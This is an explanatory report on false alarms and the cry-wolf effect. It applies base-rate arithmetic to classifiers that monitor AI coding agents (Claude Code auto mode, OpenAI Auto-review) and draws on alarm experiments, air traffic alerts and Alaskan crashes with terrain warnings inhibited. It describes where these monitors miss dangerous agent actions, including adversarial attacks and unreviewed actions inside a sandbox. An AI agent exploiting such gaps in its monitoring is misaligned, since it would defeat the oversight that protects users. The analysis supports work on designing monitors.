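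Anthropic did not publish how often agents attempt something dangerous, so the base rates here are assumptions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 83 of the roughly 483 blocks are correct, a precision of about 17%.

| Check | Assumed base rate | True blocks per 100,000 actions | False blocks per 100,000 actions | Precision |
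|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| Both stages | 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Both stages | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| First stage only | 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 8,490 | 1% |

The last row shows how the quick first stage would perform if it made the decision alone. It would miss only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but would wrongly flag 8.5% of the harmless ones.

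The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases. About nine misses out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision would stay between 15% and 19% across that range, but the number of dangerous actions missed would vary from 9 to 30 in every 100,000 actions.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, reports a miss rate far above 17%, partly because auto mode leaves some file edits unchecked.

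Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures, from August, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. After Anthropic strengthened it against attacks devised by an outside firm, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate. If that rate is still 0.4% and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a hit rate of 89% would raise precision only from 17% to 18%.

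Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it checks 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent.

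OpenAI's Auto-review, a similar monitor for its coding agent Codex, examines far fewer actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied seven. If all the dangerous actions are among the 720, they are about 14 times as common there as in the full sample, so an overall base rate of one in 1,000 becomes about one in 72 for the monitor. The higher base rate improves precision without any change to the reviewing model, but any dangerous actions inside the sandbox go unreviewed.

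No one knows how many of the seven denials were right. Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. If those users were right, its false-alarm rate is about 0.9%, and 720 harmless requests would produce six or seven denials. Real traffic contained so few dangerous actions that OpenAI had to measure the hit rate on synthetic cases. The hit rate was 90.3% in the cases that involved an overeager agent.

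Low precision does less harm when software handles the false alarms. According to Anthropic, a false block in auto mode usually leads to just one retry. False blocks would be a serious problem in long tasks if each one ended the session. A person reviewing the same blocks would have to check about six to find one dangerous action if one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, and about 49 if one in 10,000 were.

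### Why designers still choose sensitive thresholds

According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), designers usually set the threshold for a warning low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Diack and colleagues attribute the West African system's many false alerts partly to its algorithm, which favours false alarms over misses.

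There is a good argument for this. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, given what the sensors show. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, silence has an expected cost of *qM* and a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*A*. The monitor should therefore warn whenever

*q > A / (A + M)*

If a missed collision is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should warn at any probability above one in 10,001. A designer who reasons this way expects most warnings to be false and considers that acceptable.

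The argument leaves out *r*, the share of true warnings that people act on in time, which tends to fall as false alarms increase. Getty and colleagues note that when few warnings are true, operators often respond slowly or not at all. The FAA tells designers that frequent false or nuisance alerts reduce a crew's confidence in the system and may lead the crew to ignore a real alert. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of warning systems to designers who do not consider the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses.

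This effect can change which threshold is best. If auto mode only warned a person, who then had to stop the action, the chance of stopping a dangerous action would be *h* × *r*, the share of dangerous actions flagged times the share of true warnings people act on. Using the first stage alone would raise *h* from 83% to 93.4%, but also produce about 21 times as many false alarms. If people act on 80% of the full check's true warnings, the first stage alone would stop more dangerous actions only if people still acted on at least 71% of its true warnings. A designer who looks only at the classifier's test results would choose the more sensitive setting without checking whether people would respond that often.

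Wickens and Colcombe nevertheless found some support for sensitive thresholds. In their experiments, student pilots watched a traffic display with an imperfect alert while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. When the alert produced four false alarms for each miss, the pilots complied with it less than when the two errors were equally common, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that misses can be serious enough to justify extra false alarms. However, about half of the aircraft were on conflicting courses, and even with the sensitive threshold, 42 of 58 alerts (72%) in the simpler version of the system were true. The pilots therefore had far more reason to keep responding than a controller who gets two true alerts in 11 months.

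OpenAI made the opposite choice for a tool that looks for bugs in new code, accepting somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, arguing that developers will bypass a noisy check. They consider a comment worth showing only if the expected benefit of a correct one exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Developers change their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments, although a change does not prove that the comment was right.

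Bugs are also much more common than collisions. The tool comments on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex agent writes by itself, so it can reach a useful precision without an extremely low false-alarm rate. OpenAI still accepts over-sensitive checks during model training, where the results go to the training process rather than to a developer who might stop reading them.

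## The cry-wolf effect: what experiments and field records show

The cry-wolf effect, named after the fable, is a weaker or slower response to true warnings because earlier ones were false. Developers who stop reading the results of a noisy check are one example. In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible. In the cost comparison for a single flight, the effect lowers *r*, the share of true warnings that people act on in time. Some students in laboratory experiments have ignored nearly every alarm, but air traffic controllers at five US centres kept responding to true alerts even though almost half of their alerts were false.

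### Matching the alarm's record

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that about a tenth of the students instead answered every alarm when 75% were true, or none when 25% were.

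Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If a share *q* of the alarms is true and a person responds to the same share at random, the person makes the right choice in

*q² + (1 − q)²*

of cases. When a quarter of the alarms are true, that comes to 62.5%. A person who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

Ignoring them all makes sense only if a miss does little harm. An operator can use the designer's rule for when to warn to decide when to act, responding if *q* exceeds *A* / (*A* + *M*), where *A* is now the harm from a needless response and *M* the harm from a miss. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless response, a person should act on any alarm with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true. That includes every alarm in the 25% condition, where someone who matched would leave three-quarters of the true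 alarms unanswered.

If an operator matches, *r* equals the monitor's precision, the share of its warnings that are true. The monitor and operator together then stop a share of dangers equal to the hit rate times the precision. With a hit rate of 90%, they would stop 45% of dangers if half the warnings were true, but only 9% if a tenth were. Two in 315 of the West African conflict alerts were true, so a controller who matched that rate would act on about one in 158 true alerts.

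Manzey and colleagues found less matching when they tested a wider range of alarms. Their 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of passing containers. The students had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back for rework, and they could not inspect it. In every group the system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers between groups, from about 5% to about 82%, so the share of its alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%. Before the main trials, they let the students practise with the alarm, then told them exactly how often it was right.

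By the second half of the experiment, students responded on average to 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. The averages at the lower end look as if students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered only some, and three answered nearly all. A provider that sees only an average response rate of 50% therefore can't tell whether everyone answers half the warnings or half the people have stopped answering.

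The 16 students who ignored nearly every alarm were right to do so under the game's scoring rules. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so missing a bad container lost a student no more points than reworking a good one. Ignoring alarms that were usually false also left more time for the sums, and students in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed more of them. The experiment shows that people adjust to an alarm's precision, but not that they would ignore the same alarm if a miss could kill someone.

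### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

People can lose faith in a monitor's warnings, in its silence or in both. Joachim Meyer separated these responses in papers of 2001 and 2004. Compliance means acting when the warning sounds, and reliance means taking silence to mean that all is well. For a rational operator, compliance depends on the monitor's precision. Reliance depends on a different fraction:

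*share of silences that are right = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)*

A monitor's blocks can be much less accurate than its approvals. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 17% of the blocks by Claude Code's auto mode are correct. Of every 100,000 actions, it approves roughly 99,500, and only 17 of those are dangerous, so more than 99.9% of its approvals are correct. A rational user would doubt its blocks and trust its approvals. Meyer's distinction therefore implies that false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, while misses should reduce reliance but not compliance.

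Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments support part of this prediction. Both of their alerts were right about 75% of the time, but one produced more false alarms and fewer misses. Pilots using that alert made about 11% less error on the tracking task, as the prediction implies if they spent less time watching the traffic display while the alert was silent.

Compliance fell less consistently. Pilots with the alert prone to false alarms took about a second longer to respond when the tracking task was easy, or when the alert had three levels instead of two. With the two-level alert, they responded to true alerts faster than the other pilots. Wickens and Colcombe call the cry-wolf effects in their results minor, but warn that the effects may grow where fewer than half the alerts are true. They also suggest that slower responses may have made the pilots more accurate, because a conflict is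 easier to judge once it has had time to develop.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a stronger test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid. The other three groups each had a different voice alarm, which was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

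| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures it missed | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |

Students whose alarm gave false warnings still agreed with 93% of the true ones, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. They evidently checked the gauge first, since they agreed with only 35% of the false warnings. The cry-wolf effect here was a delay, the mildest form of disuse, but these students were still slower than those who had no alarm.

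Misses had no such effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its few true warnings in 0.37 seconds, as fast as anyone else. They relied very little on its silence and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

Unexpectedly, false alarms seemed to make students rely less on the alarm even when it was silent. The alarm prone to false warnings never missed a failure, so the gauge was always in range when the alarm was silent. The students should have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded and given the joystick their full attention. But when the alarm stayed silent and nothing was wrong, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, and Dixon and colleagues conclude that they were still watching the gauge. Each group had only eight students, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

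Dixon and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these results. The first is that frequent sounds may disrupt other work whatever people think of them, and the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms while the miss group heard only eight. The second is that people may notice false alarms more easily than misses and decide that the device is bad, without considering which of its two messages is unreliable.

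If noticing were the whole explanation, making misses equally obvious should remove the difference. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red or green light before each image indicated whether the target was there, and after each image the students learned whether their answer was right. Lowering the share of correct green lights from 95% to 75% did not significantly change how much students followed the red ones. Lowering the share of correct red lights by the same amount eliminated their reliance on the green ones, although 90% of the green lights were still correct.

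Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so they stop relying on "all clear" as soon as they doubt the system for any reason. A later paper, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), reports the same asymmetry in response times but not in the students' subjective estimates, so people may act on doubts they don't express when asked.

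The evidence is mixed. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, tested 125 people on a similar pair of tasks and found that they adjusted separately to the quality of the alarms and of the silences, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Schuler also describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which misses had a larger effect per percentage point. Compliance fell by roughly a quarter when precision dropped from 90% to 70%, but reliance fell as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

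If false alarms do weaken reliance, each one does more harm than a few seconds' interruption. A controller who no longer trusts a conflict alert's silence has to search the traffic as if the alert weren't there, and so loses much of the benefit of the alert being correctly silent.

### How reliable an aid has to be

An aid that is wrong often enough can make people perform worse than they would alone. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon looked for the point at which this happens, using 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference, and fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all cases, with or without a warning, in which it was right. The line crossed from harm to help at 70% reliability, with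 a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Some later authors put the crossing point at about 75%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the FAA, which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting conflicts was accurate enough to put on controllers' radar screens. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added newer ones, and measured how much each aid helped or hurt, not only whether the result was significant. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies, both by the same research group and with similar tasks, found that an aid did harm. Without those two, they could not have estimated a crossing point.

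A newer experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, fits the general range. It compared aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance.

The 70% figure doesn't suit monitors for rare dangers, because reliability counts correct silences as successes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never warns is right 99.9% of the time, and auto mode is right about 99.6% of the time even though five in six of its blocks are false. Both easily exceed 70%, although the monitor that never warns is useless. Rein and colleagues met this problem with the FAA's tool. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they left those pairs out.

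Precision would be a more natural measure for a rare danger, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped. The studies differed in tasks, participants and the number of things people had to do at once, and those differences could have hidden a real relationship.

The threshold also doesn't predict when people will switch an aid off. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. This misuse is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and it means people can keep relying on a monitor that does harm.

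### Controllers who kept responding

Students in laboratory experiments risk little more than points and small payments, while air traffic controllers who ignore a conflict alert may let two aircraft collide. Controllers have also worked with the alert for years. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar records of 495 conflict alerts from US en-route centres (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). They sorted the alerts into true and false, and checked whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's path.

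Across all centres, 45% of alerts were false, ranging from 28% at the best centre to 58% at the worst. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, as expected if they were correctly ignoring those alerts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at these centres left more true alerts unanswered or responded to them later. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals for five facilities (497 alerts, 47% false) and reports that losses of separation were no more common at facilities with more false alerts.

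This is good evidence against probability matching. Controllers who matched probabilities would have answered about 72% of true alerts at the best centre and 42% at the worst. The records contain roughly 270 true alerts, or 54 per centre on average, which should be enough to reveal a gap that large. They are less informative about small effects, because there are only five centres, and these may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. The records also don't cover places where nearly all alerts are false. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, compared with 0.6% in West African airspace.

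The controllers probably did well partly because they could see the traffic themselves. A controller who hears an alert can look at the two aircraft on the radar display and judge whether they will come too close, whereas the students in the chemical plant had nothing to look at. Wickens and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When the paths of two aircraft were harder to visualise, controllers complied less with the alert and relied more on its silence. The protection therefore seems to have been weakest in the conflicts that controllers found hardest to judge for themselves, and Wickens and colleagues suggest adapting the alert to help with those.

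Controllers also often acted before the alert. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, from five en-route centres and 17 other facilities, with recordings of what controllers said on the radio. Controllers made no response to 62% of the conflict alerts en route or to 44% of those nearer airports, and none of these cases led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

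Together these figures mean that only about one conflict alert in five to eight came before the controller responded. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore estimate that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts or unnecessary. Their estimate is far above the 45% that Wickens and colleagues count as false, mainly because it includes real conflicts that the controller had already dealt with. Wickens commented on the earlier analysis, and both studies drew on five en-route centres, so they may share some data.

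The field result is less reassuring than it first appears, because controllers had usually acted before the alert. If a controller has already turned an aircraft, distrust of the alert can't delay the response. The cry-wolf effect could therefore appear only in the minority of cases where the controller had overlooked something, which are also the cases where the alert matters most.

Training is a less convincing explanation. US controllers learn that they must evaluate every conflict alert immediately, and students in an experiment have no such habit. But the West African controllers were also professionals with a traffic display to check, and seven of those Diack and colleagues surveyed said they inhibited the alerts. The clearest difference between the two groups is that about half of the alerts were true in the United States and almost none were in West Africa. The comparison is rough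 because the US study examined what controllers did, while the West African study asked them what they usually did.

The two American studies led to opposite advice. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert's algorithm substantially. Allendoerfer and colleagues told the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because frequent interruptions add work and may dull the response to a genuine alert. They based this partly on 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006, in each of which the NTSB concluded that controllers had missed an alert or had not acted on it properly.

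Those accidents don't contradict the radar records. If controllers failed to act on one true alert in 1,000, a sample of 270 true alerts would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a failure. The same rate could produce accidents over many years and the whole country. The accidents also don't establish that false alarms were to blame, since a controller may miss an alert because the loudspeaker is too quiet or across the room.

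Larger collections of accidents and incidents have the same weakness. They contain few of the alarms that people answered correctly, so they can't be used to work out the share of true alarms that people ignored. In 2003 Bliss tabulated true, false and missed alarms in three American databases of aviation accidents and incidents, and found that alarm problems were frequent and false alarms remained a significant concern. Manzey and colleagues cite this count among analyses that trace a significant number of accidents and incidents to inappropriate responses to alarms.

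### When the effect is strong and when it is weak

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check the data behind each alarm, although checking took time away from their other task. The students ignored far fewer alarms. In the third experiment, checking took more effort, and the benefit remained. In the fourth, the students had an additional task, and according to Schuler they went back to ignoring alarms. Across the four experiments, with 256 people in all, workload mattered more than the effort of a single check.

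A simple calculation shows why checking is so often the right response to a doubtful alarm. Suppose a check costs *k* and always reveals the truth. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of *qM*, acting on it immediately costs (1 − *q*)*A*, and checking costs *k*. Checking is therefore the cheapest choice when

*k / M < q < 1 − k / A*

Schuler presents a fuller version of this rule, which the engineer Jessie Yang proposed in 2024. With invented costs of $5 for a check, $200 for a needless response and $50,000 for a miss, an operator should check any alarm whose chance of being true is between 0.01% and 97.5%. The operator should ignore alarms below that range and respond to those above it without checking. Almost every warning in this report falls within the range.

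By this rule, the 19 West African controllers who said they checked each alert acted sensibly, as long as missing a conflict is worse than making about 158 checks. The seven who inhibited the alerts were justified only if they would have caught the conflicts anyway by watching the traffic themselves.

People do shift from obeying to checking as precision falls, though less sharply than the rule implies. Schuler combined the results of 22 earlier studies in which people had an imperfect aid and a second task. For each ten-point fall in precision, people obeyed alarms without checking about seven points less often and checked them about five points more often. The two responses were equally common at a precision of about 70%, and checking was more common below that. The estimate for checking is much less certain because it comes from only three of the studies. Schuler compares this crossover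 point with Wickens and Dixon's threshold of 70%, but their threshold is the share of all cases in which the aid is right, not the share of alarms that are true.

The rule depends on having time to check. A controller whose conflict alert predicts 40 seconds ahead can study the display before speaking to a pilot. The false alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment delayed responses to true ones by about 1.3 seconds, which would take up a quarter of the five seconds a crew has to begin a TCAS climb. A "pull up" warning in cloud is even harder to check, because the pilot can't see the ground. The cry-wolf effect is most dangerous in such cases, because hesitating has the same result as ignoring the warning.

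How people respond to an alarm depends on its history as well as its current precision. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which people identified vessels with an automated aid whose reliability changed partway through, either from 55% to 95% or from 95% to 55%. People who started with the more reliable aid sharply reduced their use of it when it got worse, while those who started with the less reliable one increased their use only slowly after it improved.

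A provider that fixes a noisy monitor should therefore expect a delay before users respond to its warnings as readily as the new error rates justify. Operators who have only become slow to respond can learn from the better warnings because they still hear them, unlike operators who have inhibited the monitor or turned on a bypass mode.

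## How Alaskan crews came to inhibit their terrain warnings

By 2016, pilots at several small airlines in Alaska were routinely inhibiting their terrain alerts. They flew single-engine aircraft, often a few hundred feet above the ground, where TAWS gave nearly continuous warnings. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, the former NTSB investigator Roger Cox lists five aircraft that hit high ground in Alaska between 2010 and 2016 with their alerts inhibited.

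The last of the five was Ravn Connect flight 3153, which Hageland Aviation operated. On 2 October 2016 it hit a ridge near Togiak, in southwest Alaska, killing both pilots and the only passenger.

### Flight 3153

The aircraft was a Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Its captain had about 6,500 flight hours and had flown between the villages of Quinhagak and Togiak 26 times in the previous 11 months. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) reports that none of the pilots investigators interviewed had concerns about his judgement. His wife said he had become more cautious after several friends died in air crashes.

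That morning the crew flew from Togiak to Quinhagak at 4,500 feet, well above the mountains. After eight minutes on the ground, they took off for Togiak at 11:33. This time they stayed at about 1,000 feet above sea level, only 500 to 700 feet above the ground.

A second Hageland Caravan left two minutes later and at first followed a similar path at a similar height. Its crew met unexpected fog in the valleys, turned south over lower ground and landed safely. Flight 3153 had passed the same point about five minutes earlier and kept going. It climbed during its last four minutes and hit the ridge at about 2,300 feet, some 200 feet below the nearby peak. The NTSB concluded that the plane had probably flown into cloud.

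### A 200-foot gap between two rules

Federal rules and Hageland's manual let pilots fly by eye in daylight as low as 500 feet, but the TAWS began to alert at 700 feet. A pilot flying legally at 600 feet therefore set off the alarm.

Honeywell, which made the equipment, simulated the flight from three position reports sent six minutes apart by a tracking device. In the simulation, "pull up" sounded for most of the flight. The message repeats until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, so a crew flying low to stay under cloud can stop these nuisance alerts only with the inhibit switch.

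Hageland's chief pilot told the NTSB's hearing that flying at 500 feet was not "inherently unsafe". Low cloud often left pilots only the space between 500 and 700 feet, she said, and hundreds of other operators used the same minimum. She blamed the equipment standard for not fitting the flying rules. More than two-thirds of Hageland's destinations also lacked the weather reports or radio coverage needed for instrument flight, in which pilots follow routes and altitudes that keep them clear of terrain even in cloud.

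So the pilots pressed the switch to inhibit their terrain alerts. The crew of the second Caravan did this that morning, and one of them later could not remember when they had turned the alerts back on.

### No rule for switching back on

In its guide for pilots, Honeywell reserved the inhibit switch for landing at airports missing from the database or, in good weather, at certain airports close to unusual terrain. It told pilots not to use the switch in normal operations.

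Hageland had no written policy on inhibiting the alerts. Its managers told investigators that pilots could do so only in clear conditions, when they could see that they would not hit anything. The company had no rule for switching the alerts back on.

Pilots developed their own habits for turning the alerts back on. One check airman, a pilot who assesses other pilots, did so while going through the descent checklist, although the checklist did not include that step. Another pilot waited until after landing. The check airman also advised colleagues to keep a hand near the switch until they had passed the terrain that caused the alert, which would work for a single hill but not for 20 minutes of flight.

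The switch could also stay on from one flight to the next. The same check airman thought she might have boarded an aircraft and found the alerts already inhibited. Honeywell recommended a self-test before every flight, which would reveal that the alerts were inhibited, but Hageland's pilots did it only before the first flight of the day, and Flight 3153 was on its third leg.

The chief pilot called the white reminder light extremely conspicuous and very difficult to ignore. The NTSB was less confident, because pilots who often fly with the light on may stop noticing it. It also cited research showing that pilots often forget tasks they meant to do later, particularly when they are busy or interrupted. A pilot who has just flown into cloud near mountains is very busy, and needs the alerts most at that moment.

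### The warning the crew would have had

Honeywell had to assume a path for the end of the flight. Its simulated aircraft climbed to 2,300 feet and held that height for the last three nautical miles. On that path, the system gave a "caution terrain" alert 46 seconds before the collision. Ten seconds later it issued "terrain, terrain, pull up", then repeated "pull up" until impact.

The real aircraft covered its last nine nautical miles in about four minutes, at an average of roughly 135 knots. At that speed, the caution would have come about 1.7 nautical miles from the ridge and the warning about 1.4. A crew that took ten seconds to react to the warning would have had 26 seconds left. They would have needed to climb at about 460 feet per minute to reach the height of the peak in that time.

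The NTSB judged that the alerts would have given the pilots enough time to escape. The climb-rate gauge in the wreckage had a mark at 2,500 feet per minute, so the pilots may have pulled up hard, but too late to clear the ridge.

The accuracy of the timings depends on the assumed flight path, because nobody knows when the climb began. The timings also don't measure how a crew would have reacted to "pull up" after hearing it for most of a 24-minute flight. The simulated alerts seem to have paused during the climb, so the crew would have heard a new warning, but in the same voice and words as the false ones.

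The evidence that the crew had inhibited the alerts is circumstantial. The impact destroyed the memory chip that would have recorded whether they did. Investigators found the switch in the normal position, which leaves the alerts on, but its button had broken off and the crash could have moved the switch.

The NTSB therefore inferred from the pilots' likely behavior that the alerts were "likely inhibited for most, if not all" of the flight. Hageland's pilots routinely inhibited them, the second crew did so minutes later on a similar path, and leaving them on would have meant near-constant noise. The NTSB could not rule out that the alerts were on at the end, but said it did not know why, in that case, the pilots failed to escape in time. A hard climb just before impact would fit either a late response to a warning or a sudden sight of rock.

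The pilots also had a moving map that could show dangerous terrain in red. It worked independently of TAWS, so the inhibit switch did not affect it. But the map made no sound and someone had to look at it, so when the crew inhibited TAWS, they lost the only device that would have interrupted them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to escape as soon as they entered cloud. It listed Hageland's tolerance of crews routinely inhibiting the alerts, and its poor guidance on restoring them, as a contributing factor.

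### Ketchikan and Juneau, 2015

The evidence of inhibition is stronger for a crash the year before. On 25 June 2015, a Promech Air floatplane carrying eight cruise-ship passengers back to Ketchikan from a sightseeing tour hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2017), a separate report with the same title, gives three pieces of evidence that the alerts were off. The aircraft's display unit had recorded the setting, investigators found the switch in the inhibit position, and a passenger's photograph showed it there during the flight.

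Promech's pilots told investigators that water landings and tours close to terrain often set off nuisance alerts, which they sometimes inhibited. AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* calls inhibiting the alerts common practice in the mountains.

The Promech pilot had climbed high enough to clear the ground on the usual route, which passes two almost identical mountains before turning west. He turned after the first, towards a 1,900-foot mountain that was probably hidden by clouds. The aircraft pitched up sharply in the last two seconds, which the NTSB took as strong evidence that he hadn't seen the mountain until then.

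The height he normally flew at would have protected him only on his normal route. A forward-looking terrain alert is designed for this kind of mistake because it does not depend on which route the pilot believes he is following.

Twenty-two days later, a SeaPort Airlines Cessna 207A left Juneau with four passengers on a 20-minute flight to Hoonah. The airline had cancelled most of that morning's flights to Hoonah because of poor weather, and one pilot had turned back. The aircraft flew on towards mountains instead of turning south to Hoonah, and hit a large tree at about 1,250 feet. The pilot died and all four passengers suffered serious injuries.

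The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the SeaPort crash gives the probable cause as the pilot's decision to fly visually into cloud and the company's weak control over the release of flights. This finding does not mention terrain alerts, but the NTSB's report on flight 3153 lists the crash among those in which the pilot was flying with alerts inhibited. The Cessna had a simpler class of terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), intended for aircraft not required to carry one.

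| | Promech Air | SeaPort Airlines | Hageland flight 3153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 June 2015 | 17 July 2015 | 2 October 2016 |
| Deaths | 9 of 9 aboard | 1 of 5 aboard | 3 of 3 aboard |
| Evidence that alerts were off | Recorded data, switch position, photograph | NTSB's later list of similar crashes | Simulation and the habits of other crews |
| Safer option that day | Route over water, about 5 minutes longer | Not flying, or turning back | Detour over lower ground, under 5 minutes longer |

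All three flights probably met cloud near high ground, and all three had a safer option. The pilots, not the inhibited alerts, put the aircraft in danger, but because the alerts were inhibited, the pilots got no final automatic warning.

### A reasonable habit and its weak point

On most low flights, inhibiting the warning was sensible as long as the pilots could see the terrain. The warning added very little, and continuous alerts made it harder to hear the radio or talk to the other pilot.

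In cloud, the warnings become more useful than distracting, but they stay inhibited. The NTSB noted that in this crash and similar ones, the aircraft hit the ground after visibility had worsened, not while the crew could still see the terrain.

Hageland's pilots often flew below 700 feet because the cloud above them was low. They therefore had most reason to inhibit the alerts on flights that were more likely than average to end up in cloud.

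Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots inhibit the alerts on 10,000 low flights and that one flight in 200 enters cloud near high ground. If pilots remember to restore the alerts on nine in ten of those 50 flights, the other five have no terrain warning. On the remaining 9,995 flights, the pilots either don't need the warning or have restored it in time, so almost all of their experience suggests that inhibiting the alerts is harmless.

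Even a crash may not stop crews from routinely inhibiting terrain alerts. In November 2013 another Hageland Caravan hit the ground near Saint Mary's, killing four people, and the NTSB also lists that aircraft among those with inhibited alerts. Three years later, Hageland still had no written policy on inhibiting them. After the Togiak crash, it added a step to the landing checklist to check that the alerts were on, and asked pilots to report each time they inhibited them. By August 2017 it had received hundreds of these reports.

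A user who starts a coding agent in bypass mode takes a similar risk. The user may choose the setting for an afternoon of harmless edits, but it still applies when the agent moves on to deleting files.

### The flights that landed safely

Investigators study crashes, so they know a good deal about five flights with inhibited alerts and very little about the rest. The second Caravan at Togiak is one of the few such flights on record that ended safely, and it is on record only because it left two minutes after one that crashed.

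Five crashes with the alerts off don't prove that inhibition makes crashes more likely. If pilots inhibited the alerts on 90% of low flights and doing so made no difference to safety, about 90% of the crashes on low flights would happen with the alerts inhibited. To measure the effect, investigators would need to know how often pilots inhibited the alerts on comparable flights that landed safely.

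Hageland's self-reports do not provide that figure. The company released about 55,000 flights a year, but the chief pilot gave only a rough number of reports and no rate. Self-reports also miss pilots who forget they pressed the switch, who are the most likely to leave it on.

Accident records also omit any benefits of inhibiting the warnings. A pilot in a quiet cockpit may have noticed fog sooner or heard another aircraft's radio call, but nobody investigates a flight that lands normally. For the same reason, the records omit flights on which a warning prevented a crash.

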